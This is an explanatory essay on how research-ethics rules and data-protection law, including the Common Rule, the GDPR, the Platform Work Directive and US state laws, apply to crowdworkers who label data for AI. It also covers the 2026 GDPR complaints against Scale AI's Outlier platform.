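Informed consent follows from respect for persons. People must have enough information to decide, understand it, and be free to refuse. The Belmont Report suggested giving people what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. Volunteers may want to know considerably more than patients, because patients accept some risk to get treatment they need, while volunteers don't need the study. Crowdworkers may need the payment, which could make it harder for them to refuse.

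### Who counts as a human subject

US regulations put these principles into practice through the Common Rule, which researchers also call the Final Rule since its 2018 revision. It applies only to research on human subjects. Research here means a systematic investigation meant to contribute to general knowledge. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a human subject is a living individual "about whom" a researcher does at least one of two things (leaving aside biological samples):

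1. obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses it;
2. obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Interaction includes any communication, so posting a task and collecting the answers probably counts. Under the rule's definitions, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), information is private if someone gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or can "readily" find out. AI agents that can name the writer of an interview for a few dollars may make more data identifiable under this definition.

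The definition gives different results for three common tasks:

| Task | What the answers describe | Is the worker a human subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging nouns and verbs | The sentence | Usually not, if the team keeps no identifying data |
| Judging whether comments are hateful | The comment, and perhaps the worker's views | Disputed |
| Filling in a personality survey | The worker | Yes |

The survey is easy to classify as human subjects research. When Yang and colleagues used personality scores to predict which brands people like, they obtained information about the workers and analysed it. Leaving out names makes no difference, because the first part of the definition doesn't require the information to be identifiable. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2018) confirms that researchers who interact with people and then study their information are doing human subjects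 research even if they have replaced the names with codes.

Tagging nouns looks equally easy, but the platform can complicate it. Shmueli and colleagues argue that an MTurk worker ID is identifiable private information because Amazon tied it to the worker's account details. They conclude that a researcher who obtains the IDs needs at least an initial ethics review, even for a mundane task. It is debatable whether a code that every requester can see counts as private, but asking the ethics board takes little effort, and a researcher who guesses wrong could break the rule.

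### Information about a worker or from a worker

Many researchers have assumed that people who label data are not research subjects. Benton and colleagues (2017), whom Shmueli and colleagues quote, gave the usual reason, which is that the researchers are studying the text, not the actions of the people who label it. If the researchers wanted to learn how people interpret language, the labellers might become subjects.

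Shmueli and colleagues reply that the line is less clear, because subjective labels and written texts also reveal something about the worker. They cite University of Washington guidance that questions about what people think of something, or how they do something, are usually about those people. Asking workers to judge hate speech fits that description well.

Ethics boards also disagree about what counts as human subjects research. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) compare the policies of several institutions in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*. At Whittier College, interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may fall outside the definition. At Loyola University, a project counts if the researchers interact with participants, even indirectly, and will publish the data. The same hate-speech task could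 therefore need review at one institution and not at the other.

Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information *about* workers from information that only comes *from* them. They argue that workers who label data usually assist the research team. Researchers sometimes label their own data, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves, so a crowdworker's labeling should have the same status. Kaushik and colleagues add that if supplying useful information were enough to make someone a research subject, every member of every research team would be one, which is absurd.

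This argument is convincing for labeling nouns and verbs, which researchers could do themselves. It is weaker when a team wants subjective labels from workers because of who they are. A team that recruits people who have experienced online abuse can't replace them with its own PhD students, because much of what it wants to learn is how those people see the comments.

For Kaushik and colleagues, whether workers are labour or research subjects depends mainly on the question that the team analyses. Workers are labour if the team trains a program on the majority vote for each comment, but subjects if it compares women's labels with men's. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea's workers were clearly subjects, because the researchers used the workers' lies and truths to study how deception relates to age and gender. Workers in experiments on crowdwork itself are also subjects. In one such experiment, Kaushik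 and other colleagues paid people $0.15 for each question they wrote about a passage. Some workers could earn another $0.15 for each question that a program got wrong, and the researchers studied how this changed what people wrote. By the same test, the people who played Wordsmith and Qrowdsmith were subjects.

Kaushik and colleagues overstate their disagreement with Shmueli and colleagues by presenting them as treating all crowdworkers as research subjects. Shmueli and colleagues call the matter a grey area and warn that a blanket rule could have a "chilling effect" on university research. The two papers still disagree about data that reveal something about workers that nobody plans to study. Kaushik and colleagues would leave those workers to employment law and workplace rules. This is reasonable in principle, but Xia and colleagues describe crowdworkers as having no social protection or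 employment benefits, so those laws and rules may not protect them much.

### Splitting a study in two

If workers count as human subjects only when a study asks a research question about them, researchers can change the workers' status by moving that question to another study. Suppose one team asks 500 workers for their age and politics and has them label hateful comments. It trains a program on the labels, then publishes the labels and survey answers under random codes. A second team downloads the file and studies how politics affects the labels. The first team may not need ethics review because it didn't analyse anything about the workers. The second may not need it because it never interacted with the workers and can't identify them, though a single team that did both would need review.

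Kaushik and colleagues call this a loophole and show how it can arise unintentionally. Several groups published question-answering datasets with anonymised worker codes. Geva and colleagues then used some of these datasets to train a program that predicted which worker had written a given text. The workers' experience was the same as in one combined study, but possibly no review board checked how the researchers treated them.

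A single team could also do this deliberately by submitting the collection and the analysis as separate projects. This matters most when the work is unpleasant. Kaushik and colleagues describe a study in which workers tried to make a chatbot say unsafe things, and the researchers sorted the messages the workers wrote by type of offensive language. Someone could later use such data to work out which workers were most inclined to use a particular kind of abuse, or were best at it.

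They propose adding the word "releases" to the first part of the definition, so that a team would need approval before publishing data that others could use to study the workers. This would close the loophole for published data, but it wouldn't stop a team that keeps the data and splits its own project. They therefore also suggest that boards review a series of related studies together. That is harder, because machine-learning researchers often think of their questions after they have collected the data.

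### Who can grant an exemption

Much research with crowdworkers is low-risk enough to be exempt from full review, but researchers can't decide this for themselves. Kaushik and colleagues say that an ethics board has to certify the exemption. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, in 2020 guidance that Shmueli and colleagues quote, also allows an official named by the institution to decide. Either way, a researcher at a university bound by the rule who doesn't submit a project breaks the rule, even if the board would have exempted the project.

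One exemption covers harmless tasks in which adults agree beforehand to take part and give spoken or written answers. The study can qualify if the researcher records the answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants, or if disclosure wouldn't reasonably expose them to legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. A survey about favourite brands would probably meet either condition, but a racism scale might meet neither if the answers were stored beside worker IDs. The simplest way to qualify would then be to leave out the IDs.

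Paying workers or leaving the results unpublished doesn't remove the need for review. Student coursework is usually an exception, but universities differ on whether students can later use the data for research. The University of Michigan lets people apply for permission afterwards. Winthrop University doesn't approve studies retroactively, so the student may have to collect the data again.

Conferences also put some pressure on researchers to get ethics review, through checklists such as ACL Rolling Review's. Authors may answer no if they give a reason, so the lack of a review doesn't necessarily prevent publication.

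### Why companies often fall outside the rule

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the scope clause in *Redline of Unofficial Final Revised Common Rule* (2017). Each agency adopts the rule separately. For example, AmeriCorps, the federal agency for national service and volunteering, published a substantively identical version in the Federal Register (2024). Nearly all US universities apply the rule to every project, regardless of who funds it.

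A company that funds its own studies is usually not bound by research ethics rules unless it has agreed to be. It can give the same workers the same personality survey as a university without consulting an ethics board. A worker's protection therefore depends on who posted the task, which the worker may not know. Shmueli and colleagues worry that stricter rules for universities would put university researchers at a disadvantage.

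### Assumed consent and written consent

Review and consent are separate protections, so a study can have one without the other. Renkema-Padmos and Baum (2014), in *Through the Frosted Glass*, tested whether a see-through address bar on Apple devices could make fake websites look safer. They showed people a screenshot of a real or fake login page for Gmail or Bank of America and asked whether the site was safe or secure. They collected 3,001 responses through Google's survey service and 73 through CrowdFlower.

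In one study, the researchers didn't ask participants for informed consent. They assumed "implicit consent for non-harmful tasks" because the participants were working on a crowdsourcing platform, and they didn't tell them afterwards what the study was about. They also stored the CrowdFlower workers' IP addresses to catch repeat answers, and expected the platforms' terms of use to allow this. They planned to remove the addresses before sharing the data.

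A worker who accepts a task to judge a screenshot has agreed to do that, but it is a stretch to say they have also agreed to whatever the description leaves out. The Belmont commission allowed researchers to withhold information only if the study needs it, the hidden risks are minimal, and there is a plan to explain things afterwards where appropriate. The phishing study needed to hide which pages were fake, and its hidden risks were probably minimal, but it gave workers no explanation afterwards. Renkema-Padmos and Baum blamed this largely on the platforms' technical limits, and doubted that participants would have read an explanation. Eickhoff and colleagues' keyword game also hid its purpose, but the phishing study may have left workers with a wrong belief about which bank page was safe.

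Sony AI's approach was much more explicit. In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) showed MTurk workers three faces at a time and asked which looked least like the other two, to model how people see faces. The main part of the dataset has 638,180 judgements from 1,645 workers, each linked to the worker's age, gender identity, nationality and ancestry.

Workers received an information sheet, a consent form and a separate form about how their data would be collected and used. They agreed to have their answers and all four personal details published. The researchers paid $15 an hour whether or not the work passed quality checks, replaced worker IDs with random codes and assessed the privacy risks. Workers had to answer at least two of three English questions correctly, which gives some assurance that they could read the forms.

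The project offered fuller consent than many university studies, but it had no ethics review, so nobody outside the project checked the forms. The workers may also not have foreseen what their answers could reveal. Andrews and colleagues trained a model that learned how much weight each worker gave to 128 features of a face, some of which matched categories such as "black" or "east asian". A worker who agreed to publish several hundred choices between faces had, in effect, also agreed to let others estimate how much they notice race.

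### What withdrawing consent achieves

Andrews and colleagues told workers that they could withdraw their consent by writing to Sony's privacy office in the Netherlands. Most accounts of consent include a right to withdraw, and European data-protection law has its own version. Its effect depends on when the worker uses it.

The team finished collecting the data in February 2022 and set the release for May 2023. A worker who wrote to Sony between those dates could have had their record removed before any outsider saw it. After the release, Sony can delete the record from its own copy and publish a new version, but it can't delete it from copies that other people have downloaded. The Creative Commons licence allows them to share and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes, so the record may already be part of someone else's dataset.

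The owner also has to know which record to delete. If a team destroys the list that links worker IDs to random codes, as privacy advice recommends, it can no longer find a given worker's answers. A team could avoid this by giving each worker their code at the end of the task and accepting it as proof of which answers are theirs. Workers would then have to keep their codes for years, and many would lose them.

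It is also hard to remove one worker's influence from a trained model. The Sony model has a separate set of 128 weights for each worker, which the company could delete. But all the workers' judgements also shaped the part of the model that turns a face into numbers, and deleting one worker's weights does not undo that. The reliable method is to train the model again without that person's data. This is practical for a small model like Sony's, which ran on a single graphics card. For a large commercial chatbot it would be very expensive, and the company would have little reason to do it for one person.

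The average worker supplied about 390 judgements, or 0.06 percent of the total. Even with an eighth of the training data, a version of the model without individual weights predicted judgements only slightly less accurately, at 58.6 percent against 62.0. The researchers would therefore lose almost no accuracy by removing one worker. The model would also change so little that the main benefit to the worker would be the deletion of their profile.

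Researchers can be honest on the consent form about when workers can no longer withdraw. "You can withdraw until 1 May, when we publish the data" is less generous than an unlimited right to withdraw, but workers can rely on it.

### What worries workers

Xia and colleagues asked MTurk workers about this directly in the summer of 2016, in a study that Syracuse University's ethics board approved. They posted the same survey separately for the United States, India and the rest of the world and kept 435 responses (194, 181 and 60). Workers described their worries and experiences in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers by topic:

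| Privacy issue | Workers who worried about it | Workers who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for sensitive information | 21.6% | 25.5% |
| Use of their data for another purpose | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| Sharing of their data without permission | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| Loss of anonymity | 12.9% | 4.4% |
| Poor data security | 12.2% | 2.1% |
| Stalking | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Spam | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Targeted adverts | 2.5% | 5.7% |

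Because the questions were open, workers reported the concerns that came to mind, and they would probably have reported more if they had ticked boxes from a list. On the other hand, the researchers dropped 31 responses for poor quality, including those that consistently answered "no" or "n/a", and some of these workers may have had no concerns. About 60 percent of the remaining workers expressed a concern. If all 31 had none, the figure would be about 56 percent.

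Workers worried about their data being reused far more often than they reported experiencing it, perhaps because reuse is hard to notice. One woman sent a requester photos of herself smoking and sweeping, and heard six months later that they were in an art exhibit. MTurk's policies didn't require requesters to say how they would use the data, so workers often lacked the information that consent depends on. Xia and colleagues recommend that every task have its own privacy policy that names the requester and states what data they collect, why, and who else will get it.

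Requests for sensitive information were the most common experience. An Indian worker reported being asked for her caste in tasks, and a Venezuelan worker deleted most of his browsing history before uploading it for a task. Another worker described requesters who ask pages of personal questions and then reject the work without paying. Only 26 percent of the workers who had received such requests also named them as a worry, which may mean that many had come to see them as part of the job.

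### Does needing the money make consent unfree?

An American worker in the survey uploaded a photo of his health insurance card for a study of what people dislike about health insurance. He felt he had given up very sensitive information, but the task paid $25, far more than most.

The Belmont commission distinguished coercion, a threat of harm, from undue influence, an excessive or improper reward. It added that a normally acceptable payment can become undue influence if the person is especially vulnerable. The Final Rule lists economically disadvantaged people among those who need extra safeguards, and Shmueli and colleagues point out that many MTurk workers lived in poorer countries such as India and Bangladesh. By this argument, someone who hands over an insurance card because they need $25 for food hasn't freely consented.

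The threat of rejection also put pressure on MTurk workers to answer personal questions. Requesters could reject a submission, which cost the worker the payment and lowered their approval rate, and many requesters admitted only workers with a high rate. A worker who left a personal question blank therefore risked losing future work as well as the payment for that task.

However, most people work because they need money, and their employment contracts are still considered valid. If need made consent impossible, researchers would have to turn away the poorest workers, who would lose income they had chosen to earn, and the data would leave out their views. The commission left the same dilemma about prisoners unresolved. Respect for persons seems to require letting them volunteer, but prison conditions may push them into research they would otherwise refuse. Crowdworkers have more freedom than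 prisoners because they can skip a task, so the case for letting them decide is stronger.

Worries about undue influence can also lead to bad advice, such as paying workers less to reduce the temptation. That would leave them just as poor and get their data for less money. Xia and colleagues paid $1 for a survey that took 25 minutes on average, or $2.40 an hour, with a 50-cent bonus for 18 very detailed answers. That is clearly not an excessive reward, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle of justice.

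The two arguments are easier to reconcile if the personal question is separate from the rest of the task. A worker who can skip it and still receive full pay and a good rating has a real choice, however much they need the money. Limiting what requesters may ask is also less paternalistic than limiting who may work. Xia and colleagues doubt that the insurance study needed a photo of the card. The requester could have paid the same $25 for the worker's opinions alone.

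Separating the personal questions from the task doesn't work when the answers decide who may take part. Workers who won't give their ethnicity can't join a study that recruits by ethnicity. The requester can at least pay properly for the screening questions. *A View From Somewhere* paid workers well for the main work but one cent for the screening survey.

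## What does data-protection law require, and how does it apply to AI-training platforms?

Research-ethics rules often don't cover companies, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds both companies and universities. Since May 2018 it has applied to almost anyone who processes personal data, which means information about an identifiable living person. Processing includes collecting, storing, sharing and deleting data. Whoever decides why and how to process the data is the controller and has most of the legal duties. A research group that surveys crowdworkers is usually the controller of their answers, while the platform is the controller of their account data.

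A German university must follow the GDPR for every worker it surveys, including those in India. A controller outside the EU must follow it when offering goods or services to people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour there. A US platform that records how people in France work is monitoring behaviour. It is less clear whether the GDPR covers a US university that runs one short survey. That probably depends on whether the university deliberately recruits in the EU and builds profiles of the people who reply.

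### A survey on age, ethnicity and personality

Suppose a university in the EU asks 1,000 crowdworkers for their age, ethnicity and answers to a Big Five personality test, then has them label comments as offensive or not to find out whether groups disagree.

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, the university needs one of six lawful bases before it collects workers' personal data. Consent is one, but a public university may instead rely on a task in the public interest, if the law gives it that task. A company may rely on legitimate interests if its interest is real, no less intrusive method would serve it, and the worker's interests do not outweigh it. A contract is also a lawful basis, but only for data the contract requires, so it would not cover ethnicity, which the university does not need to know to pay for labels.

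Researchers can ask for consent for ethical reasons and still use the public-interest task as their legal basis. When the legal basis is consent, a worker who changes their mind can withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was. Under the public-interest task, the worker can only object, and the university may be able to continue using the data. The information sheet must state which basis applies.

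Ethnicity needs a further justification because it is special-category data, along with health, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometrics used to identify someone. Article 9 bans processing such data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not an exception. The two exceptions that suit a survey are explicit consent and scientific research with a basis in EU or national law. Workers could give explicit consent by ticking a box beside the words "I agree that the university may use my ethnicity to compare how groups label comments".

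| Question | How the GDPR treats the answer | A less intrusive version |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Ordinary personal data | An age band |
| Ethnicity | Special-category data | Broad groups and an option to decline |
| Big Five test | Usually ordinary, but scores could indicate health | Only the traits the study will analyse |

Personality is not on the special-category list, but the EU's Court of Justice reads the list broadly. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, it held that publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation, so the strict rules applied. A high neuroticism score is not a diagnosis, but a researcher who uses the scores to estimate workers' risk of depression is probably processing health data. Since the university has to justify the ethnicity question anyway, it loses little by asking for explicit consent to the personality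 test too.

Consent must be specific, informed and freely given. Article 7 requires courts deciding whether consent was freely given to put particular weight on whether the controller made a service or contract conditional on data that the contract doesn't need. This happens when workers must state their ethnicity to get paid for labelling comments. The university can largely avoid the problem by letting workers skip the question for the same pay, unless it recruits people because of their ethnicity and so needs the answer.

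The GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". This rule, called data minimisation, is the hardest to satisfy with a standard form. The university can argue that it needs to know workers' ethnicity to compare ethnic groups, but detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group, and a minority that makes up 6 percent of 1,000 workers contributes only 60. For that group, the ethnicity question can't serve its purpose unless the university recruits more of its members or expects a much larger gap. The personality test needs a separate justification, and the possibility of an interesting finding is a poor one, given how little personality explained in earlier studies of labelling.

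### Seeing and erasing the answers

A worker can ask for a copy of their data, and the university has one month to reply. It can take up to two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the delay within the first month. The worker can also ask for erasure, for example after withdrawing consent, if the university has no other legal basis for processing the data.

Random codes complicate both rights. If the university can show that it can no longer tell which record belongs to which worker, it doesn't have to keep extra information just to answer such requests. Under Article 11, the rights apply again if the worker provides something that identifies their record, such as a code they received at the end of the task.

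Published data are harder to erase. A controller that has made data public and must erase them also has to take reasonable steps, given the cost and available technology, to inform other controllers using the data. E-mailing the research groups known to use a dataset seems reasonable, but it won't reach someone who downloaded the file anonymously.

Research gets several concessions:

- Researchers can reuse data collected for another purpose, because the GDPR doesn't treat research as incompatible with the original purpose.
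- They can keep data longer than other controllers.
- They can refuse erasure if it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.
- National law can limit the rights to access, correct or restrict data, and to object, where those rights would do similar damage.

All of this depends on safeguards, including pseudonymising the data where the research allows it. Removing one person's record would rarely ruin a dataset of 1,000, so the university would find it hard to refuse a single erasure request before publication. It would have a better case for refusing once other researchers had built on a fixed version of the data.

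The research exception for special-category data also varies by country. Germany, for example, allows researchers to process such data without consent if they need the data and their interests considerably outweigh the participants'. Private companies can do scientific research too, but it would be harder to argue that a company labelling data to improve its own product is doing so.

### Coded data after EDPS v SRB

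Pseudonymised data remain personal for whoever holds the list that connects codes to people. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice considered whether they are also personal for anyone else.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, to comment. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the list matching codes to names. The SRB's privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte, and several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions.

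The Court decided three things that matter for crowdwork:

- An opinion is closely linked to the person who holds it, so it is personal data about that person, and nobody has to examine its content or effects to establish this.
- Coded data are not personal data for everyone. A recipient who can't reasonably identify the people may be holding data that are not personal from its point of view.
- The duty to inform people about recipients depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The SRB should have mentioned Deloitte even if Deloitte could identify nobody.

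The case concerned the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets the shared definitions in the same way.

A worker's written explanation of why a comment is hateful is an opinion, so it is personal data for a university that can link it to the worker. A ticked box marked "offensive" probably is too, although the Court's case concerned written comments. If the university sends the coded labels to a partner laboratory, the laboratory may have no GDPR duties regarding them. The university must still name the laboratory, or at least the type of recipient, on the information sheet.

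Publishing the file on the web is different because anyone can download it, including a colleague who knows the worker took part. Data is personal if anyone is reasonably likely to be able to identify the person, given the cost and time required and the technology available. A conversation that was anonymous in practice in 2018 may therefore be personal data now that an AI agent can try to identify its writer for a few dollars. Researchers who call a free-text dataset "anonymised" because they removed the names are taking a growing legal risk.

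In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, and would not become so merely because a later recipient could. That would go further than the Court did and could help anyone who publishes coded datasets. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the EDPS urged legislators to reject the change. It can take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to it, so researchers who plan a release around it risk that it won't be adopted.

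### The complaints about Outlier

Outlier belongs to Scale AI, a San Francisco company in which Meta holds 49 percent. noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, announced five complaints against Scale on 27 October 2026 in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. It worked with the French association Intérêt à Agir, the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works.

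Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that each complaint represents one worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. A company with a main office in the EU normally deals with one lead regulator, but according to the complaints, Scale has no such office. The four regulators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same software.

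Some of the evidence comes from a DiPLab report published on 15 October, which *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes as based on 35 interviews and a technical analysis. The researchers planned to use the report in court. *AI Workers' rights litigation* (Le Bonniec and Casilli) describes the project as interviews, followed by a search for possible GDPR violations and a series of legal actions. Because the research was meant to support legal action, an independent check of its findings would be useful. A regulator can check at least the technical claims by opening the site and recording what the browser sends and where.

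The allegations below are unproven. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, compared them with Scale's policies and noted on 3 November that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

| Subject | What noyb and DiPLab allege | What Scale's policies state |
|---|---|---|
| Trackers | Outside companies receive details of workers' activity without valid consent | Scale may share personal information with social-media and advertising networks for marketing |
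| Session recording | A file of a worker's activity can be replayed as a video | A separate tool takes screen images on some projects |
| Identity checks | Workers face invasive, repeated biometric checks | Scale may collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements |
| Access requests | Four workers asked for their data and got no answer | – |

#### Trackers and session recording

noyb alleges that tools linked to TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook, Sprig and Datadog receive IP addresses, identifiers and page details while people work. Carrer counts 16 tracking tools in the DiPLab report and adds that some data reach AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters put the number at up to 19, as Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) recounts. The difference hardly affects the legal question. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working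 on?" asked Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get consent before storing or reading information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. If noyb's account is right, Scale will have difficulty arguing that an advertising tracker is necessary for ranking chatbot answers. The argument is stronger for a tool that reports software errors, but it weakens if the tool records everything a worker does on the page.

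The complaints describe that level of recording. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Reuters, the trackers capture keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session.

Scale also has a screen-monitoring tool, which is separate from this alleged recording. According to its notice of 19 August 2026, the tool captures images about once a minute on monitored projects, and sometimes video. The images can include other tabs, notifications and other people's information. Scale normally deletes the images after seven days and the video after 90. It states that the tool doesn't use the webcam or microphone, or capture keystrokes that don't appear on the screen. Popular AI points out that these limits apply only to the tool, so they can't be used to infer what the web trackers do.

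#### Whether workers agreed

Scale calls the claims unfounded and inaccurate. According to Rijo, it told The Register that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. Scale told Reuters that verification and monitoring protect against fraud, keep clients' information confidential and help it pay people accurately. It added that contributors start the screen recorder themselves, and that it does not sell their personal data or use it to train customers' models.

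Disclosure matters because collecting data secretly would break the GDPR whatever the purpose. Disclosure isn't consent, however, and in its screen-monitoring notice Scale expressly relies on legitimate interests, not GDPR consent. Workers who refuse monitoring can't start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it, but they can still work on others. Scale seems wise not to call this consent, since many regulators would doubt that it was freely given.

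A regulator would therefore have to weigh Scale's interests against the workers'. Fraud is a real problem for Scale. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training work, including an advert that shows a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. Someone who buys an account and poses as a Dutch physicist could spoil a client's data, and occasional screenshots might expose them. This is a reasonable argument for a screenshot tool that workers knowingly switch on and can limit to one window, but a much weaker one for sending page details to a social network, which does nothing to catch impostors.

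The balance also depends on how much a worker is already monitored. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with workers at Outlier and its competitors, describes an on-screen timer from the software company Hubstaff that monitors staff and records their hours. Workers also sign non-disclosure agreements, and may worry that asking a colleague whether some form of tracking is normal would break one.

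#### Identity checks and access requests

Workers have to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. In *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata*, Nag (2026) reports that interviewees in the DiPLab study said they often had to share biometric data. The complaints also object that Scale repeated the checks without explaining why.

Measurements that software takes from a face to identify someone are special-category data, though an ordinary photograph is not. Scale's privacy policy mentions facial measurements. Preventing fraud may be a legitimate interest, but that alone doesn't lift Article 9's ban on processing such data. Scale would probably need explicit consent, which is hard to defend as freely given if workers who refuse get no work. It could strengthen its position by offering an alternative, such as a short video call with a staff member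 who checks the passport. According to the policy, Scale can keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last interaction, and it would have to justify keeping them that long.

The Commission's proposed amendment would allow biometric verification when the person being verified has sole control of the biometric data or the means of verification, as when someone unlocks their phone with their face. A video stored by an outside company might not qualify.

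The access complaints should be the easiest to settle, because they depend on whether Scale replied within the time limit and, if it didn't, whether it had good reason to ask for proof of identity first. Scale's replies could also help with the rest of the dispute, because a worker's file would show much of what Scale had collected and who had received it.

noyb is asking the regulators to fine Scale and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators can also order a company to stop processing the data, which might matter more to workers.

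In 2024 the Italian regulator fined the delivery company Glovo €5 million for misusing riders' data and banned further use of their facial-recognition data. The fine followed an investigation that The Progressive Post credits to Reversing.Works. The case is comparable, although Glovo had an Italian subsidiary and tracked riders in the street. It shows that at least one of the four regulators will act on this kind of evidence.

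### The Platform Work Directive

The GDPR covers every kind of data controller, so it has few rules specific to platforms. Directive 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, adds rules for companies that organise paid work through automated systems, including work done entirely online. It applies to work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based. Its data rules protect freelancers as well as employees, so a platform can't avoid them by classifying workers as contractors.

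Article 7 limits what a platform may do with automated monitoring and decision-making systems. Among other things, a platform may not use them to:

- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state;
- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers;
- collect data while the person isn't working or offering to work;
- infer someone's ethnic origin, health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation or trade union membership;
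- identify someone by comparing their biometric data with a database of many people.

These limits apply from the start of recruitment. A system that used typing speed to estimate whether a worker was anxious would break the rule on psychological state, even if the worker had consented.

It is less clear whether Article 7 covers personality tests. The Big Five measures lasting traits, which are arguably different from psychological states, but a typical neuroticism question, such as whether someone often feels blue, comes close to both. The directive also binds platforms, so a university that posts a personality survey on one isn't directly subject to Article 7. A platform would be taking a serious risk if it stored the scores and used them to decide who saw which tasks, or if it inferred workers' politics from their hate-speech labels, which some earlier studies suggest is possible.

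The biometric rule would probably not stop Outlier's identity checks. Comparing a face with the same person's passport confirms a claimed identity, while the ban concerns searching a database to find out who someone is. The GDPR would still apply to the checks.

The directive's rules on automated decisions could affect Outlier more. Scale warns in its notice that automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld payment, in severe cases after a single capture. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers are entitled to written reasons for a suspension or a refusal to pay, and can ask for a review. One Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that the company suspended their account for an unspecified breach of policy, gave no proper response and paid nothing. The directive wouldn't have covered this worker, because the work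 took place outside the EU.

Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes automated control as a particular feature of online platform work, among software developers and teachers as well as people who do very small tasks. Carrer reports that Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers see at once, and that the first to click gets the work. A regulator that looks only at what data the platform collects would miss much of how the system affects workers.

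EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The Commission can take a government that misses the deadline to court, and national judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. But a worker generally can't enforce one against a private company, so for now protection depends on whether the worker's country has passed a law implementing the directive. The October 2026 complaints rely on the GDPR, which applies without national legislation.

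### California and Illinois

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a worker's rights depend largely on the state. California's Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees and contractors since January 2023. It applies to businesses with annual revenue above roughly $26 million, and to some smaller ones that deal heavily in personal data, but generally not to universities or other non-profits.

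A Californian worker can ask a business what data it holds about them, have mistakes corrected and, with many exceptions, have data deleted. They can also tell the business to stop selling their data or sharing it for targeted advertising. Scale's statement that it doesn't sell personal data therefore wouldn't settle a Californian complaint, because the law treats sharing for such advertising in much the same way. The main difference from the GDPR is that a Californian business can usually collect data if it gives notice and the collection is reasonably necessary and proportionate, while an EU controller must first have a lawful basis.

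Illinois is stricter about biometrics. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a private company must explain in writing why it is collecting a scan of someone's face and for how long, and get a written release. It must destroy the data when it no longer needs them or within three years of the person's last interaction, whichever comes first. People can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method, which would limit claims over repeated identity checks.

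The Illinois law is less strict than the GDPR in one respect, because it lets an employer make signing the release a condition of the job. Under the GDPR, that condition would be a reason to doubt that the consent was freely given. But a contractor in Chicago who was never asked to sign a release could still have a stronger practical remedy than one in Vienna, because they can go straight to court for a fixed sum.

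### When platforms lose control of the data

Workers' privacy also depends on a platform's security. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale had kept thousands of pages of project material in Google documents that anyone with the link could open. Some listed contractors' private email addresses. Some identified people whom managers suspected of cheating, which could harm a worker as much as a leaked address. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped staff from sharing documents publicly.

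Another AI-training company, Mercor, confirmed a security incident in 2026. It told TechCrunch that it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to AI models. Mercor's confirmation of the attack does not confirm every claim about what the attackers took, and workers who had sent the company documents had little information at first.

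The GDPR requires a controller to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay. If a breach exposes only e-mail addresses, a warning about phishing might be enough. A breach that exposes passports and face videos is much harder to remedy, because workers can't change their faces the way they can replace a passport.
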